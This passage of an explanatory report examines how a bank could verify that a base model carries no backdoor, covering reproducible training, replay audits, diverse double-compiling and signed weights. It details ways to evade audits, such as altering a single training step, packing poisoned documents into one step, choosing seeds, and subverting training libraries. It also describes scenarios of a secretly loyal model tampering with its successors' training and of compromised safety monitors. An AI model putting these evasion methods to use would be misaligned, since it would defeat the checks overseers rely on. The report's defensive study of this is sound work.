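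Running the same prompts before and after each change also helps, because the bank can then see which step to investigate if the answers differ unexpectedly. A few prompts can be enough to find a behaviour that needs no keyword. The McDonald behaviour appeared in 11.3% of answers after fine-tuning on coding data, so 25 varied prompts would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. They would almost certainly miss the "sudo" version unless some of them contained that word.

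## Reproducible training as a counterpart to reproducible builds

The bank can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try, no matter how many versions of its assistant it tests. It could instead check how the base model was made. If the declared data and code produced the published weights, then nobody added undeclared documents to the training data or edited the weights afterwards. Software developers already use reproducible builds to establish this kind of claim.

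Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. A dishonest developer could publish harmless source code and distribute a binary made from different code. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes everything that might vary, such as the compiler version and the time stamps, so the same source always gives the same binary. Anyone can then recompile the source and compare the result with the distributed binary bit by bit. If they match, everything in the binary came from the source or the compiler. Zingg and colleagues note that this also deters cheating, because any user could expose a binary that does not match its source.

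A model's training data and code correspond to a program's source code, and its weights correspond to the compiled binary. But retraining a model takes vastly more compute than recompiling a program, and two training runs almost never produce the same weights, even when neither has been tampered with.

### Why honest training runs disagree

One cause is the rounding that Chen and colleagues exploited in compiled models, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers:

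(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The exact value of the second bracket is −65,503. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition, the kind computers use for fractions, is not associative.

Training requires many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial totals. The order in which it combines them depends on the chip and the software, and can change the result. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

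*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. A chip can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. Some chips keep extremely small numbers and others turn them into zero, the difference CertiK used to make a model behave differently on a Mac. Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, and the same seed (the number that starts the random generator) gives different sequences on different kinds of chip. The usual software for feeding in data also changes the order of the documents when the number of GPUs changes.

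Each difference is tiny at first, but every training step builds on the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and data order. The three models scored 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. Their hashes are completely different, even though nobody cheated. An auditor who retrained the model and got a different hash therefore could not tell from the mismatch whether the developer had cheated.

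### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine. Most machine-learning software has a setting for this. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter because the result must be the same, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. With the three classifiers, Srivastava and colleagues could repeat each run exactly on the same type of GPU, but not on another type.

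Determinism is enough if the auditor can use the developer's type of GPU and the same software. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of adapter training this way on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. But the auditor then depends on one product, which may be expensive now and unobtainable in ten years.

Badash and colleagues found a way round this for matrix multiplication, the most important operation. They ran chosen numbers through Nvidia's matrix-multiplication circuits to work out the order of addition and the rounding rules, then wrote a program that reproduces both on an ordinary processor. Its results exactly matched those of three generations of Nvidia GPU on matrices with up to 4,096 rows and columns. The developer can train at full speed, and the auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used. The program does not control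 the rest of a training run, such as the order of the data or how multiple GPUs combine their results.

### How Open-1B works

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, presenting it as the first language model whose whole pretraining run outsiders can replay exactly. The model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens from a collection of 332 million public documents. Donaghy and colleagues removed the causes of differences between runs one at a time.

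The software library RepOps performs every sum in the same order on every chip. It never fuses multiplication with addition, and it sets extremely small numbers to zero on all chips because Apple's GPUs already do so. Its random number generator calculates the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the result does not depend on how many lanes run in parallel.

The training software shuffles the documents in an order that depends only on the seed and the list of files, joins them end to end, and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,096 tokens. It then divides the windows among the GPUs. With 48 GPUs, the first takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on, while a single GPU takes them all. Each training step uses the same windows in either case.

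The GPUs must also combine their gradients in a fixed order. An auditor's machine can then do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adding up the results in the same order.

At every step, Gensyn's cluster computed a hash of the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser state, which holds running averages of earlier gradients. Gensyn published these hashes, along with the full data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100th step. To check step 5,037, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 5,000, rebuilds the windows from the public documents, and replays the 37 steps that follow. If the developer used even one undeclared document in any of those steps, the auditor's hashes should differ from the published ones. The audit program runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

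Gensyn's own run gave the method some practical testing. Each time engineering problems interrupted the run, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and could compare the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. This was the developer's check on its own cluster, and Donaghy and colleagues report no results from outside auditors.

### What Open-1B cost

The run took 29.5 days on six nodes (servers) with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, including 27.8 days of actual training. Donaghy and colleagues put the price of reproducibility at about five times that of well-optimised training. They measured the speed of the same model design with ordinary software and with theirs:

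| Nodes | Ordinary training, tokens per second | Reproducible training, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

The slowdown shrinks with more nodes mainly because the slow network between them holds back ordinary training more. On a faster network, the slowdown with six nodes might well be greater.

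The table also leaves out hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the real run, six nodes processed 169,400 tokens per second. Ordinary training was 6.7 times as fast and would have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days.

Gensyn saved time by doing most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers used in the ordinary version. With 16-bit numbers, reproducible training on one node was 12.2 times slower than ordinary training. Partly because reproducible training is slower, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2's similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests against OLMo's 31.9. The bank would be unlikely to choose it as the base for a coding assistant. Still, Open-1B weakens the claim that nobody can verify how a set of weights was produced. Zingg and colleagues knew of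 such work at this size and limit that claim to larger models, for which the methods are still too slow.

### How much an audit has to replay

Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. Suppose an auditor replays *s* of *N* steps, chosen at random, and the developer has tampered with *k* of them. The chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. If only one step is bad, this simplifies to *s*/*N*. Checking a random 1% of the run, or about 810 steps, therefore has a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run.

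An attacker may need to falsify only one training step. A dishonest developer could train honestly up to step 40,000, edit the weights to add a backdoor, and then resume honest training. Only the falsified step would fail a replay, because every other step follows correctly from the one before it.

A full set of poisoned documents can also fit into a single training step. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, and most Open-1B steps hold 4.72 million. If the developer secretly swapped all 250 into the same step, checking a random 1% of steps would have a 1% chance of catching them. If each document went into a different step, the chance of catching at least one would be 92%.

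A backdoor planted in one early step probably would not survive the rest of pretraining, but the attacker can choose a late step. In fine-tuning, one step can be enough. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, gave small language models a single training step in which some examples taught them to refuse any request containing a trigger. With 10% of the examples poisoned, a 1-billion-weight Llama model refused 56% of requests with the trigger and 8% without it, although the results varied a lot between runs. With 25% poisoned, it refused 88% of requests with the trigger and 32% without it.

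Checking only a sample of the run is therefore of little use against a careful cheat. Somebody has to replay all of it, and the original training used 3.7 years of GPU time. Gensyn's answer is collective auditing, in which many volunteers each check a small part. It makes sense to divide the run into the 810 blocks of 100 steps between checkpoints, because checking the last step in a block requires replaying the others anyway. At the cluster's speed per GPU, one H100 would take about 22 minutes to replay a typical step and about 37 hours to replay a typical block. A home computer would take far longer.

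The volunteers would need to coordinate. If 810 of them each picked a block at random, they would leave about 37% of the blocks unchecked, and giving any particular block a 95% chance of being checked would take around 2,400 random picks. If each volunteer were assigned a different block, 810 volunteers would cover them all.

Even then, the bank would have to trust each volunteer's report. A false alarm does little harm because anyone can replay the disputed block, but a false "pass" is more serious because an attacker could volunteer to audit the block that contains the altered step. Assigning each block to several unrelated auditors reduces this risk but multiplies the computation. The bank could also replay a few blocks itself, but that would add little certainty, for the same reason that a 1% sample adds little.

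### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Earlier proposals tried to avoid requiring exact repetition. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to a verifier. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the developer's result if it is close enough to its own. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments in which the weights changed most.

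Both shortcuts help an attacker. Because honest runs differ slightly, the verifier has to allow some distance *ε* between its weights and the developer's. A dishonest developer who stays within that distance in each of *n* segments can move the weights by up to *nε* and still pass every check. A small malicious change is also unlikely to be among the largest changes, so the verifier may never check it. Researchers have since forged proofs that pass. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) write in *Verde* that such methods may suit only low-value tasks.

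Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance by having the auditor follow the developer's rounding decisions. The developer computes each layer's results in 64-bit precision and rounds them to 32 bits, which usually eliminates the differences between GPUs. When a result lies very close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, two GPUs may still round it differently, so the developer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way.

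With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for the image classifier and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The records for GPT-2 were about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed to correct only about 20 numbers in each. A dishonest developer could falsify some records to choose among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to insert a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Arun and colleagues object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay small enough for the rounding to remove.

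### Settling a dispute with a small computer

Verde, from a team led by Gensyn (the company behind Open-1B), is for a customer who cannot afford to repeat the training at all. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers, all using RepOps. If their final hashes agree, the customer accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee with a modest computer works out who is wrong.

The referee compares the hashes of the providers' checkpoints to find the last one on which they agree. The providers retrain from there to the next checkpoint, saving more checkpoints along the way, and repeat this until they isolate the first training step at which they differ. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, whose result is disputed, and repeats only that operation. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each stage, they have to redo less than 6%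 of the training to find the disputed operation.

As long as one provider is honest, the customer gets the correct result, even if another provider altered only one of 80,957 steps. This guarantee is far stronger than that of a 1% sample because the honest provider has repeated the entire run. However, the customer has to pay for at least two runs, and the guarantee fails if all the providers collude.

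The bank can use Verde on an existing base model only if the original developer trained it reproducibly, but it could use Verde on a new fine-tuning run that it commissions. The same search could settle disputes between Open-1B's developer and an auditor, who would not have to persuade anyone else to replay a whole step.

### Checking only the last layers

Seddik and colleagues propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks each training step as soon as the developer completes it. The auditor starts from the same weights and uses the data the developer declared, but retrains only the last part of the model. If the developer used undeclared data, the auditor's weights should differ from the developer's by more than rounding error. In the best case, the check was about three times faster than the training step.

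The tests used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, again with poisoned examples that caused refusals or unsafe answers. By retraining only the output layer, the auditor could detect poisoning in three of the models when poisoned examples made up 10% of a step's data. For the Llama model, detection required 50%, though retraining a few more layers made the check more sensitive. The auditor also detected when the developer had secretly run up to three extra poisoned steps.

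A patient attacker would spread poisoned documents across the run rather than poison 10% of a step. If 250 documents were spread over a run like Open-1B's, one would appear about every 300 steps, and most steps contain more than a thousand windows of text. A distance threshold could easily miss so small a change, whereas an exact hash would expose it. The method also requires the same hardware on both sides, and it works poorly with LoRA, which usually leaves the output layer unchanged. It may be most useful inside a company, where a supervisor wants to catch an insider before the damage spreads.

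### Replaying a fine-tuning run

Exact checks become practical when the training run is short. Xia and colleagues studied the case of a customer who pays a provider for fine-tuning and wants to know whether the provider did the work as agreed. The provider saves checkpoints and records during training, then hashes them so that it cannot change them later. An auditor picks steps at random and replays each one from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

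In one test, the researchers trained an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and deliberately included two false records and a skipped update. Training took 363 seconds on one GPU. A random audit of ten steps found one of the false records after 145 seconds and stopped before reaching the skipped update.

As in pretraining, an auditor who checks only a sample of steps will probably miss a few bad ones. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of directly selecting a single bad step is 5%. The chance of selecting at least one is 23% if there are five bad steps and 41% if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual records. In three runs, the most unusual 15% of steps included three of the five in which the provider had quadrupled the learning rate. When the provider had instead skipped five updates, that 15%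 included none of them in two runs and one in the third. A provider that knows how the auditor ranks the steps can also make its false records look ordinary.

For a run this short, the customer can have someone replay all of it, which takes about as much compute as the original training. The overhead of making the run repeatable depends on how many kinds of hardware must produce identical results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* gives another comparison, from a reinforcement-learning run in which the team made two programs, one for training the model and one for running it, produce bit-for-bit identical results.

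| Experiment | What agrees exactly | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, adapter for a 7-billion-weight model | Machines with the same GPU type and software | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Srivastava and colleagues, two small models | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Arun and colleagues, adapter for an 8-billion-weight model | Different GPUs, using RepOps | 2.3 times |
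| vLLM, reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-weight model | Training software and running software | 2.4 times |

These figures have different baselines, so small differences between them mean little. They do suggest that repeating a fine-tuning run exactly is already practical, especially if the auditor rents the same type of GPU.

Replaying the fine-tuning is practical, but it cannot show whether the bank's base model has a backdoor, because the replay starts from the base model's weights without checking them. If those weights contain the Heron backdoor, an accurate replay will reproduce whatever the fine-tuning left of it. The replay can clear the company that did the fine-tuning of tampering, but if the bank did the fine-tuning itself, it learns almost nothing new. To rule out tampering with the base model, someone has to replay its pretraining. For Open-1B, that takes years of GPU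 time, compared with minutes for the fine-tuning, and the developers of most popular base models have not released the data that a replay would need.

### From "reproduced" to "no backdoor"

If volunteers replayed all of Open-1B's training and every hash matched, that would rule out undeclared documents, secret extra steps and edits to the weights, including the neuron editing that Microsoft demonstrated. These are the easiest ways for a dishonest developer to plant a backdoor.

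Reproducing a training run would not rule out poison in the declared data, since a faithful replay also reproduces any backdoor those data create. When Xia and colleagues simulated audits of runs whose declared data contained poison, the audits caught it 0% of the time.

An audit lets an auditor be certain which documents a model was trained on. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove the model's biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present. The auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from those documents, and nobody can read 332 million of them. Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering that others had done when they compiled the collections, so an outsider could have planted poisoned documents long before Gensyn downloaded them.

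Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can also poison a model through the selection or order of its training data, without adding a bad document. Open-1B's seed, 42, determines the order of its data. A dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep the one that gave the most useful result, and replaying the training with that seed would still reproduce the model. Setting the seed with publicly chosen randomness would prevent this.

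The auditors also use the developer's software. The audit program depends on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call a proprietary library. If the library added a backdoor during training, it could add the same one during the replay. A second team could guard against this by writing its own version, which would have to follow the same rules for rounding and the order of operations to produce the same bits.

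Reproducibility does make poison in the declared data easier to investigate later. If a programmer at the bank noticed in 2028 that the assistant writes unsafe code for Heron, anyone could search the published documents for "Heron". They could then replay the affected steps without the suspicious documents and see how the weights differ. With an ordinary open-weight model, there would be no data to search and no exact run to compare with.

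## Applying diverse double-compiling to model training

An audit that depends on RepOps cannot expose a backdoor that RepOps adds. Compilers have a similar weakness, because programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with an older one, which can insert a backdoor. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proved that a second, unrelated compiler can expose such an attack. The method compares outputs bit for bit, so it suits some parts of model training much better than others.

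### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, made the attack famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack targeted the C compiler, which is itself written in C.

Thompson started with a harmless example in which programmers want the compiler to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical-tab character. They write the character's numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the new binary translates "\v" into 11. The number then exists only in the binary, and each binary inserts it into the next one it compiles.

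The attack uses the same trick:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password that Thompson had chosen.
2. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. Thompson compiled this source, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

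Anyone who compiled the clean source with that binary got another subverted compiler. Reading the source would not reveal the attack. A reproducible build would not reveal it either, because the subverted compiler produces the same subverted binary from that source every time.

Thompson tried this on real users. Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) that the victims never noticed, but *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives a later account from Thompson in which they did notice something. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself, and the users broke the copying mechanism while playing with it, perhaps without realising what it was.

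### Wheeler's test

Let *c*(*s*, *C*) be the binary that compiler *C* produces from source *s*. The tester has a suspect compiler binary *A* and its published source *s*_A. The developers say they built *A* with a parent compiler *P*, often just an older version, whose source is *s*_P. The tester chooses an unrelated compiler *T* and compiles twice:

stage 1 = *c*(*s*_P, *T*)

stage 2 = *c*(*s*_A, stage 1)

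The tester then compares stage 2 with *A*, bit by bit.

Stage 1 and *P* have different bits, because two compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source. But they are translations of the same program, so if both translations are correct, they behave the same way and must produce the same output from the source *s*_A. *P* produced *A* from that source, and stage 1 produced stage 2, so *A* and stage 2 should be identical. If *P* was subverted and added a backdoor to *A*, stage 2 will lack it, because *P* was not used to make stage 1.

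*T* can be slow, and it only has to compile one program. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. Schneier points out that the test fails only if both compilers carry the same infection, and that the tester does not need to know which one is clean.

### What the proofs assume

Wheeler used an automated prover to find three proofs in formal logic, then checked them with a second program. The main proof shows that if stage 2 equals *A*, then *A* corresponds exactly to its source. It assumes that *T* compiles *s*_P correctly and that *s*_P describes a compiler that translates *s*_A accurately.

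The second proof shows that an honest compiler will pass. It also requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same binary from the same source. The third proof makes one of the second proof's conditions easier to establish when the tester knows which compiler built *P*.

The tester also has to obtain the real *A* and the real source, and run the test on machines that do not interfere with it. If stage 2 differs from *A*, at least one assumption is false, but the cause may be innocent. A match does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it, which is far easier than reading a binary.

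### The demonstrations

Wheeler tested four compilers, including two versions of a small Lisp compiler, one of them malicious. The malicious version failed the check, and the differing bits revealed code that looked for a login program. Early mismatches with tcc, a small C compiler, came from ordinary defects.

The largest test used version 3.0.4 of GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, with Intel's compiler as *T*. The results did not match at first because GCC stored the name of the folder where Wheeler built it, and its build scripts copied one library from the first stage instead of recompiling it. After Wheeler dealt with both problems, every bit matched. Wheeler had built the suspect binary himself because Fedora Linux's developers had not recorded enough detail for anyone to rebuild their GCC binary.

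At least one outside project has used the method. The developers of GNU Mes, a C compiler intended as a trustworthy base for building a whole operating system, got identical binaries on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that it adds only limited confidence, because the GCC versions are so closely related.

### From compilers to training

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version of this test for trained models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* draws an analogy between Thompson's attack and neural networks, whose weights could implement almost any function, including a backdoor. The mapping and three adaptations below are inferences from Wheeler's assumptions rather than established methods.

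| In Wheeler's test | In model training |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and their order, training code, settings, random seed, starting weights |
| Parent compiler | Training software, the compilers and chips it runs on, and any teacher model |
| Binary | Finished weights |
| Unrelated compiler | Unrelated software and chips, or an unrelated model |
| Bit-by-bit comparison | Comparison of the weights' hashes |

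Training for the bank's assistant starts from the base model's weights. These weights count as part of the source because they are an input to the training run, but nobody can read them the way they would read source code.

Training can be made deterministic, as diverse double-compiling assumes, but this slows it down, as it did for Open-1B. Training can also partly meet the assumption that both compilers implement the same language. Two teams can write compilers to the same language standard, and fixed rules for rounding and the order of additions could similarly define what two training libraries must compute. But no standard specifies which answer a teacher model should give to a prompt, so two untampered teachers will produce different data, and the students trained on that data will differ too.

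Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that small differences are harmless when an adversary is involved. This is a problem for a tester who wants to accept weights that are nearly equal. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards that a compiled model might meet. Semantic equivalence requires exactly the same outputs as the original on every input. Decision equivalence requires only that the final decisions match. Observable decision equivalence requires the decisions to match only on inputs that somebody has tested. The compilers in their study met only this last standard on ordinary models, which left room for their backdoors.

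The greatest loss in moving from compilers to models is readable source. Wheeler's test replaces inspecting a binary with reading source code, which is much easier. For a model, it would replace inspecting weights with reading hundreds of millions of documents, and some of the dangerous ones may look innocent. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes testing one way an attacker might produce such documents. The attacker would copy a half-trained model, make the copy secretly loyal, and calculate how its weights had changed. They would then search for harmless-looking data that pushed the original's weights in the same direction.

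Wheeler compiles twice because the tool and the product are both compilers. In model training, the weights do not run the software that trains them, so repeating the run once is enough if only the software and chips are in doubt.

### Models that shape their successors

Thompson's compiler could pass on its backdoor because it built the next compiler. A model is in a similar position when it generates or filters its successor's training data, or writes the successor's training code.

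A model can pass on a backdoor through data without intending to, but less reliably than Thompson's compiler, which passed on the whole attack every time. In the experiment with female names and French, the students showed the backdoor only about a quarter as often as their teachers. If the rate fell by the same factor in the next generation, it would be about a sixteenth of the original teachers' rate. A successor that starts from new random weights would probably inherit even less through meaningless data, although visibly bad examples could still teach it the behaviour.

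A model that tampers with training code could copy itself just as completely. In Forethought's scenario, a secretly loyal model does much of an AI company's research and makes sure that later models share its loyalty. In another version, a password activates the loyalty, and each running copy that sees the password passes it on to other copies. Neither has been reported, but Forethought presents both as threats to prepare for and thinks they could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

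However, models have a growing opportunity to tamper with their successors. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, who said that AI wrote all of the code they contributed in December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne expect a misaligned model to have ample chances to tamper unless developers put safeguards in place.

Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in the source of one version and disappears from the next. The binary of the bad version can still infect later versions whose source is clean. Similarly, a poisoned model could write training data for its successor and then drop out of use. An auditor who checked only the successor's training run would assume those data were safe. Wheeler's remedy is to test every release before anyone builds with it. For models, that would mean checking every ancestor that supplied data or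 code.

### Repeating the run on unrelated hardware and software

The adaptation closest to Wheeler's test repeats a training run with different tools. Let *D* stand for everything the developer declares, including data, code, seed and starting weights. The developer trains on one stack (the software and chips together), *S*, and the tester on an unrelated one, *S*′:

*w* = train(*D*, *S*)

*w*′ = train(*D*, *S*′)

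If the hashes of *w* and *w*′ match, neither stack added anything, unless both added exactly the same thing. A match also rules out undeclared data and later edits to the weights. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in image models by editing the weights by hand, with success rates above 96% across four datasets and four model designs, and evaded many existing defences. This test would expose such an edit however well it was hidden, because the tester does not have to recognise it.

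A subverted stack is a plausible threat. Light Blue Touchpaper describes how a malicious compiler could detect whether it is handling an image or a text model and choose a suitable trigger, much as Thompson's compiler recognised the login program. Clifford and colleagues diagram the machine-learning pipeline and mark 24 points where a defender could look for a backdoor. The diagram omits the compilers used during training, which they say an attacker could also exploit.

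Attackers have already compromised developers' tools. Clifford and colleagues mention a malicious component that got into PyTorch, the most popular training software. In 2015, a tampered copy of Apple's Xcode put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by an estimate Wheeler cites. Neither attack put a backdoor into a model's weights.

Open-1B's audits already provide the diverse hardware this test needs, but they all use the same library. The test also needs a second complete library that follows the same arithmetic rules. Ideally, the team that writes it would also build it with a different compiler, since a single compromised compiler could insert a backdoor into both libraries, as Thompson described.

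Speed matters more for model training than for compilers. A tester can wait for a slow compiler to process one program, but repeating even Open-1B's small pretraining run takes years of GPU time. If an adapter trains in minutes, the bank could repeat the training on a chip many times slower.

Like any replay, this test cannot catch a backdoor that comes from *D* itself, whether from the documents or from the base model.

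### Fine-tuning two unrelated bases

To test the base itself, the bank could fine-tune two unrelated bases on the same data. This corresponds to stopping after Wheeler's first compilation. The two resulting assistants do the same job with different weights, and there is no second step that would make the weights identical, so the bank has to compare the assistants' behaviour.

Suppose both assistants skip the database check in 2% of ordinary requests, and a backdoor makes the first skip it in 90% of requests that mention Heron. Ten such requests would probably reveal the difference. The second assistant would give the bank a baseline for telling a suspicious omission from a common mistake. But if none of the requests mentioned Heron, the two assistants would look equally good.

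The bank could get round this by running both assistants all the time and comparing their answers. If an attacker used the trigger, both assistants would then receive it. Engineers have tried the same idea with ordinary software, where it is called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system accepts the majority's answer.

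The difficulty with language models is false alarms. Two models rarely write identical code, so the bank would need software to pick out the differences that matter. If that software flagged only 1% of 10 million requests a year, the bank's staff would have 100,000 to review.

Forethought suggests training a smaller model to imitate the suspect on data without the trigger, then looking for inputs on which the two models' probabilities diverge unusually far. This comparison might produce fewer false alarms because the imitator should resemble the suspect more closely than an unrelated model would. But the imitator might also inherit the backdoor, as the French experiment showed.

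Before relying on any comparison, the bank should check that its two base models are unrelated. The statistical tests of descent can detect shared weights, but they would miss that both models had learned from the same teacher model.

### Replacing the teacher

If the bank trains its assistant on another model's answers, it can generate new answers with a teacher from a different model family. This limits the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data, because that effect is weak between families. It does not remove a backdoor already in the base model's weights, and the new teacher may have its own backdoor. A teacher from any family can also pass on behaviour that is visible in its answers.

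In Wheeler's test, the unrelated compiler can be poor, because the second compilation removes its influence on the final binary. A replacement teacher's influence stays in the student, so the bank needs a teacher that is both unrelated and good at the task, which narrows the choice.

The bank could learn more by training four assistants, one for each combination of two bases and two teachers. If both assistants built on the same base, or both trained by the same teacher, produced unsafe Heron code, the base or teacher they shared would be the likely source. The tests would again have to include Heron.

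The same reasoning applies to models that filter data or monitor other models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that safety monitors can themselves be compromised, so defenders may need some from independent sources. But an independent filter may still be ineffective. Banerjee and Aarne report that in the phantom transfer experiment, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

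### When both models share the poison

To evade Wheeler's test, an attacker has to subvert every compiler that the tester might use, in exactly the same way, before the tester chooses one. Someone who poisons public text does not have this problem, because one set of documents can reach every developer who collects data from the same sites. The attacker does not need to know which base models the bank will compare.

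Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Indirect evidence suggests it could affect base models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model at every size they tested, so a poisoner would not need to adjust the number for each model. In Banerjee and Aarne's account, Pliny's attack on DeepSeek R1 involved public code repositories that other developers could also have collected. Neither case shows the same poison affecting base models from different developers.

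Research on N-version programming gives a reason not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Wheeler summarises an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, then ran them on a million test inputs. If one program failed on an input, another was more likely than chance to fail on it too. One plausible reason is that different people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a specification.

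Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine diverse double-compiling, because the method has only one relevant input, the source code, and the deliberate changes it looks for are very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. Neither argument applies to two language models, which have to agree on a vast range of inputs and may have learned the same deliberate change from the same documents.

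A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each base has a probability *p* of carrying a certain poison, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two, from 0 for independent bases to 1 for bases that always share it. If the bank's base carries the poison, the chance that the comparison base does too is

*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1%, independent bases would share the poison in 1% of such cases. A correlation *ρ* of 0.1 raises this to about 11%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 50%. Nobody appears to have measured *ρ* for real base models, so the bank cannot estimate its risk by multiplying two small probabilities.

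Some differences between developers would lower the correlation. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning public data "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control which documents pass a developer's filters. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poison faster than smaller ones, so two bases of different sizes could learn different amounts from the same documents. A backdoor that a dishonest developer adds in private should not appear in a competitor's model. Comparing bases is therefore more useful against a malicious developer than against someone who poisons the public web.

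Schneier recommends choosing a compiler from a different era, on a different platform and with no common heritage, to make a shared infection less likely. For models, age may be the most useful difference. If the Heron library first appeared in 2024, a base whose training data end in 2022 cannot have learned to write unsafe code for that name. It would probably write worse code than the bank's current base, but it only has to serve as a comparison. The bank could use this older base to check its assistant's code for every library released after 2022, without knowing which name an attacker had chosen.

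## Signatures, provenance records and attested training

Comparing two base models shows how they behave, but not how they were made. To learn how its model was made, the bank could ask everyone who handled it to sign a statement of what they did. The weakest such statement confirms only who published a file. The strongest is a mathematical proof that a training run followed its declared procedure. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the pretraining of a large model.

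### Signed weights

A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. An attacker who takes over the page where the bank downloads a model can replace both the file and the hash printed next to it. To prevent this, the developer creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures.

Private keys are easy to lose or leak. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign without having to protect one for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs. The signature then goes into a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing tool that works with Sigstore. Because a large model consists of many files, the tool hashes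 each one and the developer signs the list of hashes.

A valid signature establishes that the holder of a particular account published exactly these weights. This rules out an altered copy that an attacker uploaded under the original name. The bank still has to trust that the signing service checked the account, that the developer kept the account secure, and that the developer is honest about everything that happened before signing.

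Attackers can also get into the release process. In early 2026, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers used a compromised component in the release process of LiteLLM, a software library for connecting to language models, to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. If that process had signed releases automatically, the malicious version would have carried a valid signature.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about a model's training and release to the model file. They therefore designed their checking system to handle unsigned models.

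### Records of how a model was made

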